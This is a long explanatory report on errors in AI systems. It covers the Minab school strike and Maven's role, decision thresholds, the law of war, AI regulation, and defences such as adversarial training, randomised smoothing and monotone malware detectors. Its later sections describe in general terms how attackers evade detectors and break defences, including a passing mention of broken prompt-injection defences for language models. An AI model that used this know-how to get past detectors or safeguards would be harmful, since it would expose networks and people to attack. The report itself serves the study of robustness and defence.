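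An analyst had noticed the change as early as 2019. According to Bloomberg's investigation, as summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the analyst recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that also describes a missed note and unconnected systems.

Commanders may have had another chance to catch the mistake. CNN's sources say the Pentagon's software for preparing targets included alerts to re-verify old intelligence, which senior officers ignored for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources say no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. CENTCOM's team for that work had shrunk from ten people to one.

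Accounts of AI's part in this have changed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which staff select and vet in advance, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Bloomberg's sources later said Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

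Both accounts can be true, since human analysts could have put the site on the list and Maven could have passed the error on with a recommendation attached. None of these sources describes a vision model misclassifying the school as a base. Erfan's headline goes too far, because the investigators he cites list reliance on AI as one of several failures, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

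The role of language models is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes Claude as a tool that scans and summarises documents for Maven, and says language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. Neither account connects Claude to the choice of the school.

The UN mission examined whether the attack was lawful. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd the same day. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself and rejected the explanation that they hit it by accident while attacking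 the base. This is compatible with the reports of old data, since the missiles seem to have gone where their operators sent them and the mistake was about what stood there.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

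The Pentagon could settle much of this but had published nothing by 23 October, according to EconoTimes. CNN's Cohen reported in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that an investigator had submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. Cohen's sources also said commanders had never ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official disputed the implication, telling Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Until the findings come out, stale data is the best-supported cause, and claims about how much Maven contributed remain allegations.

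Better image recognition might have helped, because software that compares old and new satellite pictures could have detected the playground. Albergotti's sources say reviewers could have asked for such a comparison if they had noticed anything odd, but it's unclear whether anyone did. A model that works only from the target list would have repeated the mistake. If 1% of the 5,500 targets had been out of date in the same way, 55 strikes would have hit the wrong kind of site, however well the software recognised buildings.

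The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the official databases, so a person has to act on what it flags. According to CNN's sources, the officers in charge had warnings about old data before Minab and went ahead anyway.

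## Why is each of these outcomes judged unacceptable?

People call a missed intrusion, a bank account opened by an impostor and a missile strike on a school unacceptable, but they can mean different things by the word. They may mean that the harm from an error outweighs the system's benefits, or that the outcome is forbidden whatever the benefits, as an attack on civilians is. They may also mean that a system exceeds a limit in a standard or regulation, such as NIST's maximum of one false match in 10,000 comparisons.

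These outcomes are unacceptable in different senses, which call for different arguments. A company may reasonably tolerate a few more missed intrusions if a cheaper detector saves enough money, but saving money does not justify attacking civilians. A face matcher that accepts 1 in 5,000 strangers exceeds NIST's limit even if no impostor has ever used it.

A missed intrusion is judged unacceptable mainly because of its cost. The same is true of accepting a false identity, but identity services may also have error limits to meet, and part of the cost falls on someone who never dealt with the bank. Attacking the wrong target may break the law of war, depending on what the people who chose it knew and checked.

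### When to act on a warning

The question of cost has a simple mathematical answer. Suppose a case is a real threat with probability p. Acting on it is a mistake if the case is harmless, and that mistake costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive. Ignoring it is a mistake if the threat is real, and that costs C_FN, the cost of a false negative. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP and ignoring costs p × C_FN, so acting is cheaper when

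p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed threat and a false alarm are equally harmful, the operator should act when the probability of a real threat is above 50%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, that threshold falls to 1%.

Suppose each false alert costs $50 of an analyst's time. A missed intrusion has a 95% chance of being noticed soon and cleaned up for $1,000, and a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage. A miss then costs $50,950 on average, so opening an alert saves money on average if it has more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. In the base-rate example at the start, about 1% of alerts were real, which is ten times that threshold. Opening all of the roughly 10,000 alerts would cost about $500,000 and prevent about $5 million in losses.

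A detector whose alerts are wrong 99% of the time can still be worth having if the company has enough analysts to check them. If they can open only 1,000 alerts, they will find about 10 of the 99 intrusions the detector caught, and every false alert takes time they could have spent on a real one.

By contrast, the rule sets a high threshold for firing a weapon. If a commander considers killing civilians by mistake 999 times as bad as letting a military target escape, the commander should fire only when at least 99.9% sure.

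The right threshold also depends on what action the alert triggers. When a camera system reports a gun in a school, a guard can check the footage with little effort, so even a weak alert is worth checking. Sending armed police requires much stronger evidence because a false alert can then do far more harm, as it did to Taki Allen in Baltimore County.

All this assumes that p is right. A model's score may estimate p well for ordinary traffic but very badly for traffic designed to score low.

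### Why an average error rate misleads

Suppose a detector misses 1% of attacks in tests. An attacker who tries 100 times, with an independent 1% chance each time, gets through at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the detector could miss only about 1 attack in 10,000.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, so an attacker gains more by varying the attack than by repeating it. A detector might miss every attack of one kind and catch every attack of 99 other kinds, which also gives a 1% average miss rate if the test contains each kind equally often. An attacker who picks one kind at random and repeats it 100 times would then have only a 1% chance of getting through, while one who tries each kind once would be certain to succeed.

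An attacker can also reuse an attack that works. Suppose a detector missed only 1% of attacks in tests. If the hundredth attempt gets through and the attacker repeats it successfully 900 times, the detector has missed 901 of 1,000 attacks, or about 90%.

A company would patch a flaw in ordinary software once it knew about it, but a learned model is harder to fix. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security and AI specialists, that a fix may require expensive retraining, that retraining can make the model worse on ordinary inputs, and that sometimes no fix is feasible. Companies may therefore leave a system online with a weakness they know about. But Musser and colleagues also note that weaknesses can be short-lived where a company updates its model often, which agrees with the retraining experiment at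 Carleton University.

The attacker's 99 failures may also trigger 99 alerts, and a service can lock out someone who keeps trying. The calculation is most worrying where attempts take little effort and nobody recognizes that they are related.

An average error rate is a reasonable guide to errors that nobody causes deliberately, as long as the test conditions resemble the real ones. Fog makes a camera miss more people, but no attacker chose it to exploit the model's greatest weakness.

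### The intrusion nobody sees

Analysts see their false alarms but not the intrusions they miss, so operators know C_FP from daily experience but have to guess at C_FN and the number of misses. Raising the threshold therefore seems harmless to a team that has dealt with thousands of false alarms and heard of no misses.

The cost of a miss also grows the longer it goes unnoticed. An intruder who controls one employee's laptop may find a password that opens a file server, and from there reach the backups the company would need to recover from ransomware. In the example above, the rare $1 million disaster accounts for $50,000 of the $50,950 average. An operator who estimates C_FN from intrusions that staff caught early will therefore set it far too low.

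These are good reasons to give a miss a large but finite weight. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risk and sets no maximum miss rate for detectors. A hospital should set C_FN much higher than an online shop does, because patients may die if its systems stop working.

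### Who pays for a false identity?

A bank that accepts an impostor may lose little itself. In the ABN AMRO case, the court ordered compensation that came to less than €300 per account. The people whose documents the fraudster used never chose the bank or its software, but they may have to explain accounts they didn't know existed.

A bank that counts only its own losses will be too lenient. Suppose accepting an impostor costs the bank €300 and turning away an honest customer costs it €100. The bank minimizes its expected loss by refusing applicants whose chance of being an impostor is above 25%. If the impersonated person also suffers €2,000 of harm, and the bank counts it, the threshold falls to about 4%. The bank would then refuse an applicant with a 10% chance of being an impostor, whom it would have accepted when counting only its own losses.

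Liability rules can narrow this gap by making the bank pay, but they mostly depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. In the EU, a bank must generally refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise, and the customer bears at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. US law limits a consumer's share to $50 if they report the problem within two business days. These rules help when an impostor fools the bank's identity check and empties an account, but often not when a cloned voice persuades the customer to send the money, because the customer authorised that payment.

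Britain has gone further by requiring its banks, since October 2024, to refund most individuals whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to vet the people who open accounts with it. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, so it would not have protected a company the size of Arup.

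Refunds can't repair all of the harm, because people whose biometric data is stolen can't get a new face or new fingerprints the way they can get a new bank card within days. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from its personnel records.

This argument is a little weaker for faces than for fingerprints, because a face was never secret. The bank can also change how it encodes a customer's face, which makes a stolen embedding useless. But a forger who has built a convincing fake of someone can try it for years on every service that person uses, and the victim can't change their face as they would a password.

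### What the law of war forbids

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military objectives. The law on targets starts with this duty of distinction, not with a weighing of losses against gains, partly because nobody can compensate a dead child. If a building is a working school and nothing else, no military advantage justifies aiming at it.

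The duty of precaution requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it turns out not to be. If they are in doubt about a place that civilians normally use, such as a school, they must presume that it is civilian. Following the cost rule could lead a commander to fire at a building with a 60% chance of being a barracks, if the barracks mattered enough. The presumption is meant to rule that out, although the treaty doesn't set a percentage for "doubt".

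The treaty does require harm to be weighed against benefit in one situation. An army may attack a genuine military target even if it expects to harm civilians nearby, unless that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

An attack that mistakenly kills civilians after proper checks may still be lawful, because lawyers generally judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In the Minab case, the alleged decision to ignore prompts to re-verify old intelligence therefore matters more than whether an analyst or Maven put the school on the list.

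Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the Protocol. The United States nevertheless accepts distinction as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Pentagon long disputed the presumption about doubtful buildings, but added a similar one to its law of war manual in 2023.

The opposite error, in which a model misses a camouflaged tank, may get soldiers killed. No treaty forbids an army to overlook a target, so this error is judged by the harm it causes.

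### Limits without numbers

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, describes risk as "unacceptable" when, for example, significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present. In such cases, NIST recommends that development and deployment stop safely until the people responsible can manage the risk.

But NIST lets laws, industry norms and the organisations themselves determine how much risk to tolerate, so two companies can follow the framework and accept very different miss rates. It also warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use. This applies especially to tests without an attacker. NIST is revising the framework.

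The EU's AI Act is binding, but its wording is similarly open. Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 gives a maximum error rate. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life, until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", and to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

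Neither applies yet, because an amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include some law enforcement uses. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI that is part of a product or serves as its safety component.

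Even then, the two articles won't cover most of these systems. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Annex III leaves out biometric checks that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, such as a bank's selfie check. Under the Act's introductory notes, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so an ordinary intrusion detector is probably outside too. But a police system that searches a crowd for wanted faces does count as high-risk, where the Act permits it at all.

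Providers must now mark AI-generated content, including deepfakes, and make it detectable. According to VdA, this obligation took effect on 2 December 2026, after a delay. It should help identify content from law-abiding companies, but a fraudster can choose a generator that leaves no mark.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. The first version, from 2012, defined such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its aim, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. It listed human error and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes. Aiming to minimise failures means accepting that some will happen, so the policy treats them more as a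 risk to reduce than as something forbidden, although the law of war still applies.

The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service overview (March 2026). The Department of Defense explained at the time that senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless it meets specific exemptions. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's summary, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the weapons must also work as intended, stay within a geographical area, allow an operator to stop them and be "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation". The word "suitably" leaves much to the reviewers' judgement, especially since nobody has a general defence against adversarial patterns.

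These requirements may already have changed. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, a period that ended in early September, and to review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could endanger American troops and their allies, and asked what the Pentagon would do if the new version shortened testing.

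The directive's definition also leaves a gap. If a human made the final decision at Minab, as Petraeus believes, the strike didn't involve an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, however much Maven's recommendations influenced it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

### The UN decision of November 2026

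Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. On 21 November 2026 they gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

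Decisions need consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding rules. According to JURIST, a campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

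The states had agreed on more than the November result suggests. In early September the experts adopted a report by consensus, and their chairman presented it at a preparatory meeting, as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records. The report requires human judgement and control to ensure that these weapons comply with the law, and requires that their expected effects can be understood. Austria complained that a few delegations had insisted on late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. It wanted a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable".

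In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that pose an "unacceptable risk" of breaking that law. These include unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people directly. The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons but limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use.

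According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), this proposal defines unpredictable weapons as those whose users can't foresee what their use of force will do. A weapon that behaves predictably on a test range may become unpredictable against an enemy who has found an adversarial pattern that its model misreads, so a test of predictability that left out such an enemy would miss this risk.

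Russia told the September meeting that existing law covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. It also argued that human control matters, but that each state should decide its form.

### Everybody makes mistakes

Every detector makes errors, and according to NIST, trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive because it diverts effort from the risks that matter most. For intrusion detection, this is enough to justify accepting some missed attacks, since a company that refused any detector with a miss rate above zero would have no detector. The argument is weaker for a targeting system. The law tolerates honest mistakes only after feasible checks, and users who know in advance that a model errs in snow or against painted patterns have more to check.

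People sometimes make bad mistakes too. In 2014 White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. NIST's limit for software is 0.01%, and if similar-looking people raised that rate by the ratio found in the Department of Homeland Security's tests, it would still be only about 0.1%. These tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but software is clearly better at this task when nobody is forging the pictures.

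Against a forger, the software may lose some of its lead over the officers. If each of 200 officers independently had a 14% chance of accepting an impostor, about 28 would accept a forged picture. The software would probably reject the same picture. But a forged picture that did pass would pass at every branch using the same model and threshold, and the forger could send it to all of them in an afternoon.

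There is little public evidence on how well people and AI identify targets, but human analysts did better than Maven in Pentagon data published in 2024. NIST considers a human baseline necessary for systems that replace human work, but hard to establish because people and AI do the same task differently. For example, an analyst who is unsure about a building can ask a colleague who has been there. Maven works much faster, which helps when an army must respond quickly but is dangerous when the target list contains an old mistake.

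### What refusing would cost

Refusing an imperfect system can also do harm. NITRD's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), the summary of a US government workshop, describes AI that could analyse an attack in seconds instead of days or weeks, in principle fast enough to respond during the attack. Suppose a company suffers 100 intrusions a year at the average cost of $50,950 used above. A detector that attackers can evade half the time would still save the company about $2.5 million a year, minus the cost of running the detector.

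That calculation compares the detector with having no detection at all. If the company already has analysts who catch 60 of the 100 intrusions and replaces them with the detector, it will miss ten more intrusions a year. Similarly, a bank that stopped accepting remote applications would shut out customers who live far from a branch, and its branch staff might do no better than the passport officers.

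Russia claims that autonomy in weapons has big advantages and could reduce harm. The ICRC replies that promoters often make such claims about new weapons, while the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". Russia gave no data, and we can't tell from the devastation in a war fought with advanced weapons how many civilians would have died in the same war without them. An army could also use precise weapons to hit more targets, which could raise total civilian deaths even if each strike killed fewer civilians.

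These are disagreements about facts, at least in principle. Researchers could measure how often a system errs when someone is trying to fool it, how its error rate compares with that of the people it replaces, and whether civilian deaths fall. Armies have most of the evidence and publish little of it.

No amount of data would settle some other disagreements. Suppose a careful study showed that an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers did when given the same task. Someone who objected only because the weapon made too many mistakes should then change their mind. The ICRC would still object, because it also opposes replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". JURIST reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called such weapons "morally repugnant", which isn't a claim about error rates either. A supporter could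 answer that the civilians who survived would hardly care whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

Identity fraud raises the same question on a smaller scale. A bank's managers might know how many people a lenient identity check would harm and still disagree about whether cheaper accounts for a million customers justify harming a hundred people who never asked for an account. Liability rules can make the bank compensate those hundred people, but those people would still bear a risk for someone else's convenience.

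## How far can the model itself be made robust?

Developers can look for the inputs that fool their model before an attacker does, and train the model to classify them correctly. They can also build the model so that certain changes never help an attacker. Both approaches work to some degree, but only against the kinds of change the developers had in mind.

### Training on attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its average error J on the training examples. Adversarial training instead reduces the error on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make:

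min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_‖δ‖≤ε J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an example, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the largest change permitted. The attacker picks δ to make the error as large as possible, and the developer picks θ to make that worst error small on average. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits this min-max formulation to Madry and colleagues.

In each training step, the program attacks every example in a batch, usually with the small steps of projected gradient descent, and pulls the input back whenever the change exceeds ε. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered examples, using their correct labels. The program computes its attacks on the next batch against the updated model, so the attacks adapt as the model changes.

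The toy detector computed s = 2a − b + 0.5c and raised an alert above 1. An attacker could get a flow with a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1 past it by changing each feature by just over 0.286. Adversarial training might produce s = a + c instead. The flow still scores 2, but the attacker now has to change each feature by more than 0.5. However, the new detector ignores b, which may have been a useful sign of harmless traffic. A harmless flow with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.5, which used to score 0.25, now scores 1.5 and causes a false alarm.

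Adversarial training also takes much more computation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes common methods that run a 10-step attack during training. Each attack step needs its own gradient, so one training step takes about 11 gradient calculations instead of one. Accuracy under attack may also peak and then fall as training continues.

### Results on image benchmarks

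The best-known figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls a popular benchmark. Three follow gradients, and the fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The newest robust models date from 2024. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

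| Test | Permitted change | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack | Average accuracy lost to robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in each colour value | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length of 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 in each colour value | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
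| ImageNet | 4/255 in each colour value | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

A change of 8/255 means each colour value can move by up to 8 steps on its 0–255 scale, which is hard to see. The "total length" is the Euclidean length of all the changes together, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

The last column compares robust models with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture. Bunzel also gives averages that include approximate matches, but one of these looks wrong. The reference accuracy for the top CIFAR-100 model works out at 95.34%, the figure Bunzel uses for the same network on CIFAR-10.

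An accuracy of 75.3% under attack is impressive for a classifier, since accuracy typically drops to near zero without a defense. It is less reassuring for a security system, because an attacker who fails with one malicious input can try another.

These figures also apply only to changes within ε. Training searches for the worst δ only within that limit, so it does not specifically prepare the model for a sticker that changes a few pixels by 200 levels.

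Training a model on an attack doesn't guarantee good protection against it. Alatawi retrained her traffic detectors on examples from eight attack methods. Afterwards, the fast gradient sign method succeeded 3% of the time and projected gradient descent 5%. But a method that estimates gradients from queries still succeeded 44% of the time, and one that searches for the smallest sufficient change succeeded 39% of the time. That last method had succeeded only 9% of the time against ensembles without adversarial training.

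### A guarantee with a radius

Adversarial training can show that a model withstood the attacks tried against it. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. One common method is randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* credits to Jeremy Cohen and colleagues.

The software makes many copies of an input and adds random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model classifies all the copies, and the software returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, the answer cannot change within a radius of

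R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The guarantee works because an attacker who changes the input only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If that move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most answers stay the same. In the worst case, a change of length r reduces the top answer's probability from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, a change of 0.32 reduces it from 90% to about 74%, and a change of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where the top two answers tie.

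The software has to estimate pA from a sample, so it uses a conservative lower bound. With two classes and σ = 0.5, if all 100 copies give the same answer, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.933 and the radius is 0.75. If all 10,000 copies agree, the radius is about 1.6. A hundred times as much work only about doubles the radius, which is a small gain for a detector that has to keep up with a busy network. More noise can also increase the radius, but it makes the input harder to classify, which lowers pA.

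### What the radius means for a real object

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly, moves each number by about 0.012, or 3 of 255 levels. If an attacker repaints a patch of 100 pixels, changing each of their three colour values by half its range, the change has length √300 × 0.5 ≈ 8.7, more than 13 times the radius of 0.64. Printed glasses and patterns on car roofs are changes of this kind. Slightly turning a face or driving a car past the camera also changes many pixels at once.

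For network traffic, the changes that the certified radius covers depend on how the detector scales its features. Adding a few packets can move a flow outside the radius, so NetMasquerade could evade a certified detector without violating its guarantee. The radius may also cover flows that can't exist.

Many malware detectors use yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks to read text messages. Adding one feature changes a 0 to a 1, which is a distance of 1, so a radius of 0.64 doesn't cover even the smallest real change.

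A certified robustness radius does not help against a good deepfake of a bank customer, because the face matcher correctly measures the two faces as similar.

### Features that are hard to change

A detector can rely more on evidence that an attacker can't remove without breaking the attack. For example, malware that steals text messages usually has to request permission to read them, so the attacker can't drop that request. But many harmless apps request the same permission, so a detector that used only such evidence would raise many false alarms.

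Another approach spreads the detector's weights over many features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. SecSVM, a malware detector from 2019, works this way. It helps against small changes, but two recent tests found that a determined attacker can still change enough features to evade it.

### Scores that cannot fall

Attackers often evade malware detectors by adding harmless content, as Skylight did with text from a video game. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and raises an alert when the total exceeds 1. Malicious features with a total weight of 3 trigger an alert, but adding ten harmless-looking features with a weight of −0.3 each brings the total down to 0.

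In a monotone model, the score can't fall when someone adds content. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a monotone detector for Android malware. It turns each feature of an app into a list of 200 numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position across all features. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but never lower them. The score is a weighted sum of the maximums, with no negative weights, so it can't fall either.

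MalSets also reads the text of each feature instead of looking it up in a fixed list. This matters because 85% of the distinct features in the later test data did not appear in the training year's data.

The researchers trained detectors on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with 400 newly labelled apps each month for retraining. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. In the strongest attack, the attacker had full knowledge of the model and at each step chose the piece that lowered the score most.

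| Detector | F1 score without attack | Detected malware that evaded it under attack | F1 score when attacked apps also entered retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |
| Same design without the monotone restriction | 48.1% | 96.5% | 30.3% to 36.7% |
| MonoGBT, an earlier monotone detector | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% |
| SecSVM | 26.9% | 100% | 3.4% to 5.5% |

The ranges cover two kinds of attacker. One stopped as soon as the detector accepted the app. The other kept going until the app scored so low that the operator probably wouldn't pick it for labelling. The second attacker did more damage to the unrestricted design.

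The zeros in the table follow from the mathematics, so a cleverer choice of additions wouldn't change them. But the restriction lowers F1 by nearly 10 points when nobody attacks, and raises it by only about 2 to 8 points when every malware author attacks. An operator who expects little evasion might reasonably prefer the unrestricted model. However, an attacker who knew nothing about the unrestricted model and added code at random still got 46.9% of the malware it had previously detected past it.

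Part of the loss in accuracy from using a monotone detector is unavoidable. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one plus some others, the detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app.

The guarantee covers additions only. Herzog and colleagues left out attackers who remove or disguise malicious features, and they calculated the effect of added code from stored data instead of rebuilding each app. They used one dataset, on which even the best detector had an F1 score below 50%. The idea is also harder to apply to network traffic, because an added packet can raise or lower the mean packet size.

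### Do several models help?

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, in the hope that an attacker can't fool them all at once. But adversarial examples often transfer between models, and then all the models make the same mistake.

In Alatawi's tests, voting and other ordinary ensembles missed 52% to 60% of the altered attacks, about as many as the average undefended model (56%). Adversarially trained single models missed 25% on average, and an adversarially trained ensemble missed only 3%. (The paper's abstract gives the undefended rate as 41%, which doesn't match the 56% in its results.)

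The 3% is the best recent figure for traffic, but it probably makes the ensemble look more robust than it is. Alatawi's transferred attacks changed features instead of packets, and the ensemble had been trained on examples from the same eight methods. None of the attacks was designed specifically to defeat the ensemble. The paper also doesn't state how much the attacks could change each feature, so an operator can't tell how large a change the ensemble withstood.

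*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winning entry in a 2025 competition for robust Android malware detectors. Its adversarial training, adapted to yes-or-no features, switches the most influential ones on or off and limits changes that would break the app. The detector runs two networks trained this way in sequence, and any app the first doesn't flag goes to the second.

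The competition's attacker knew the features and could query the detector without limit and see its scores, but changed the features directly. The table gives the share of malware that each detector caught. DeepTrust wrongly flagged just under 1% of harmless apps.

| Detector | No attack | Up to 25 features changed | Up to 50 | Up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
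| SecSVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| DREBIN, a standard detector from 2014 | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

DeepTrust did much better than the other detectors, but it still missed four in five malicious apps at 100 changes, even though one of its networks had trained on changes of that size. When an attacker without knowledge of the model altered actual apps, changing at most 100 features, DeepTrust caught 77.7% of them, compared with 35.8% for the next-best detector.

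An ensemble's robustness depends heavily on how it combines its models. With 25 features changed, one adversarially trained network caught 31.4% of the malware. Averaging its score with that of an ordinary network reduced this to 21.3%, because the ordinary network was easily fooled and lowered the average. Running the two in sequence caught 40.1%.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues credit the sequence's success to differences between the two networks. But with the thresholds in this experiment, the sequence flags an app if either network does. That rule catches more malware, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 1.1% to 1.7%. An attacker who knew the rule could try to lower both networks' scores together.

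Deepfake detectors have had no comparable success. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), two attacks that used full knowledge of the target succeeded on average 99.8% and nearly 100% of the time across 60 detector configurations. Adversarial training might help, but *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) notes that researchers mostly study it against attackers who know the model and neglect those who work with different models and data.

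### Defences that failed when the attacker adapted

A model can look robust simply because the attack has no useful gradient to follow, which researchers call gradient masking. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked looked robust at first for this reason.

An adaptive evaluation tests a defence with attacks designed to beat it. Suppose a system compresses every picture as a JPEG to remove small disturbances. Compression rounds numbers off, so it has no useful gradient, but the attacker can calculate one from a smooth approximation and then check the result against the real compression. If the system adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the gradient over several random draws.

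Many defences have failed such tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers broke ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017 and seven of nine newly published defences in 2018. The two that survived in 2018 both used adversarial training. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more, even though their designers had tried to test them adaptively. Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke twelve defences against prompt injection and related attacks.

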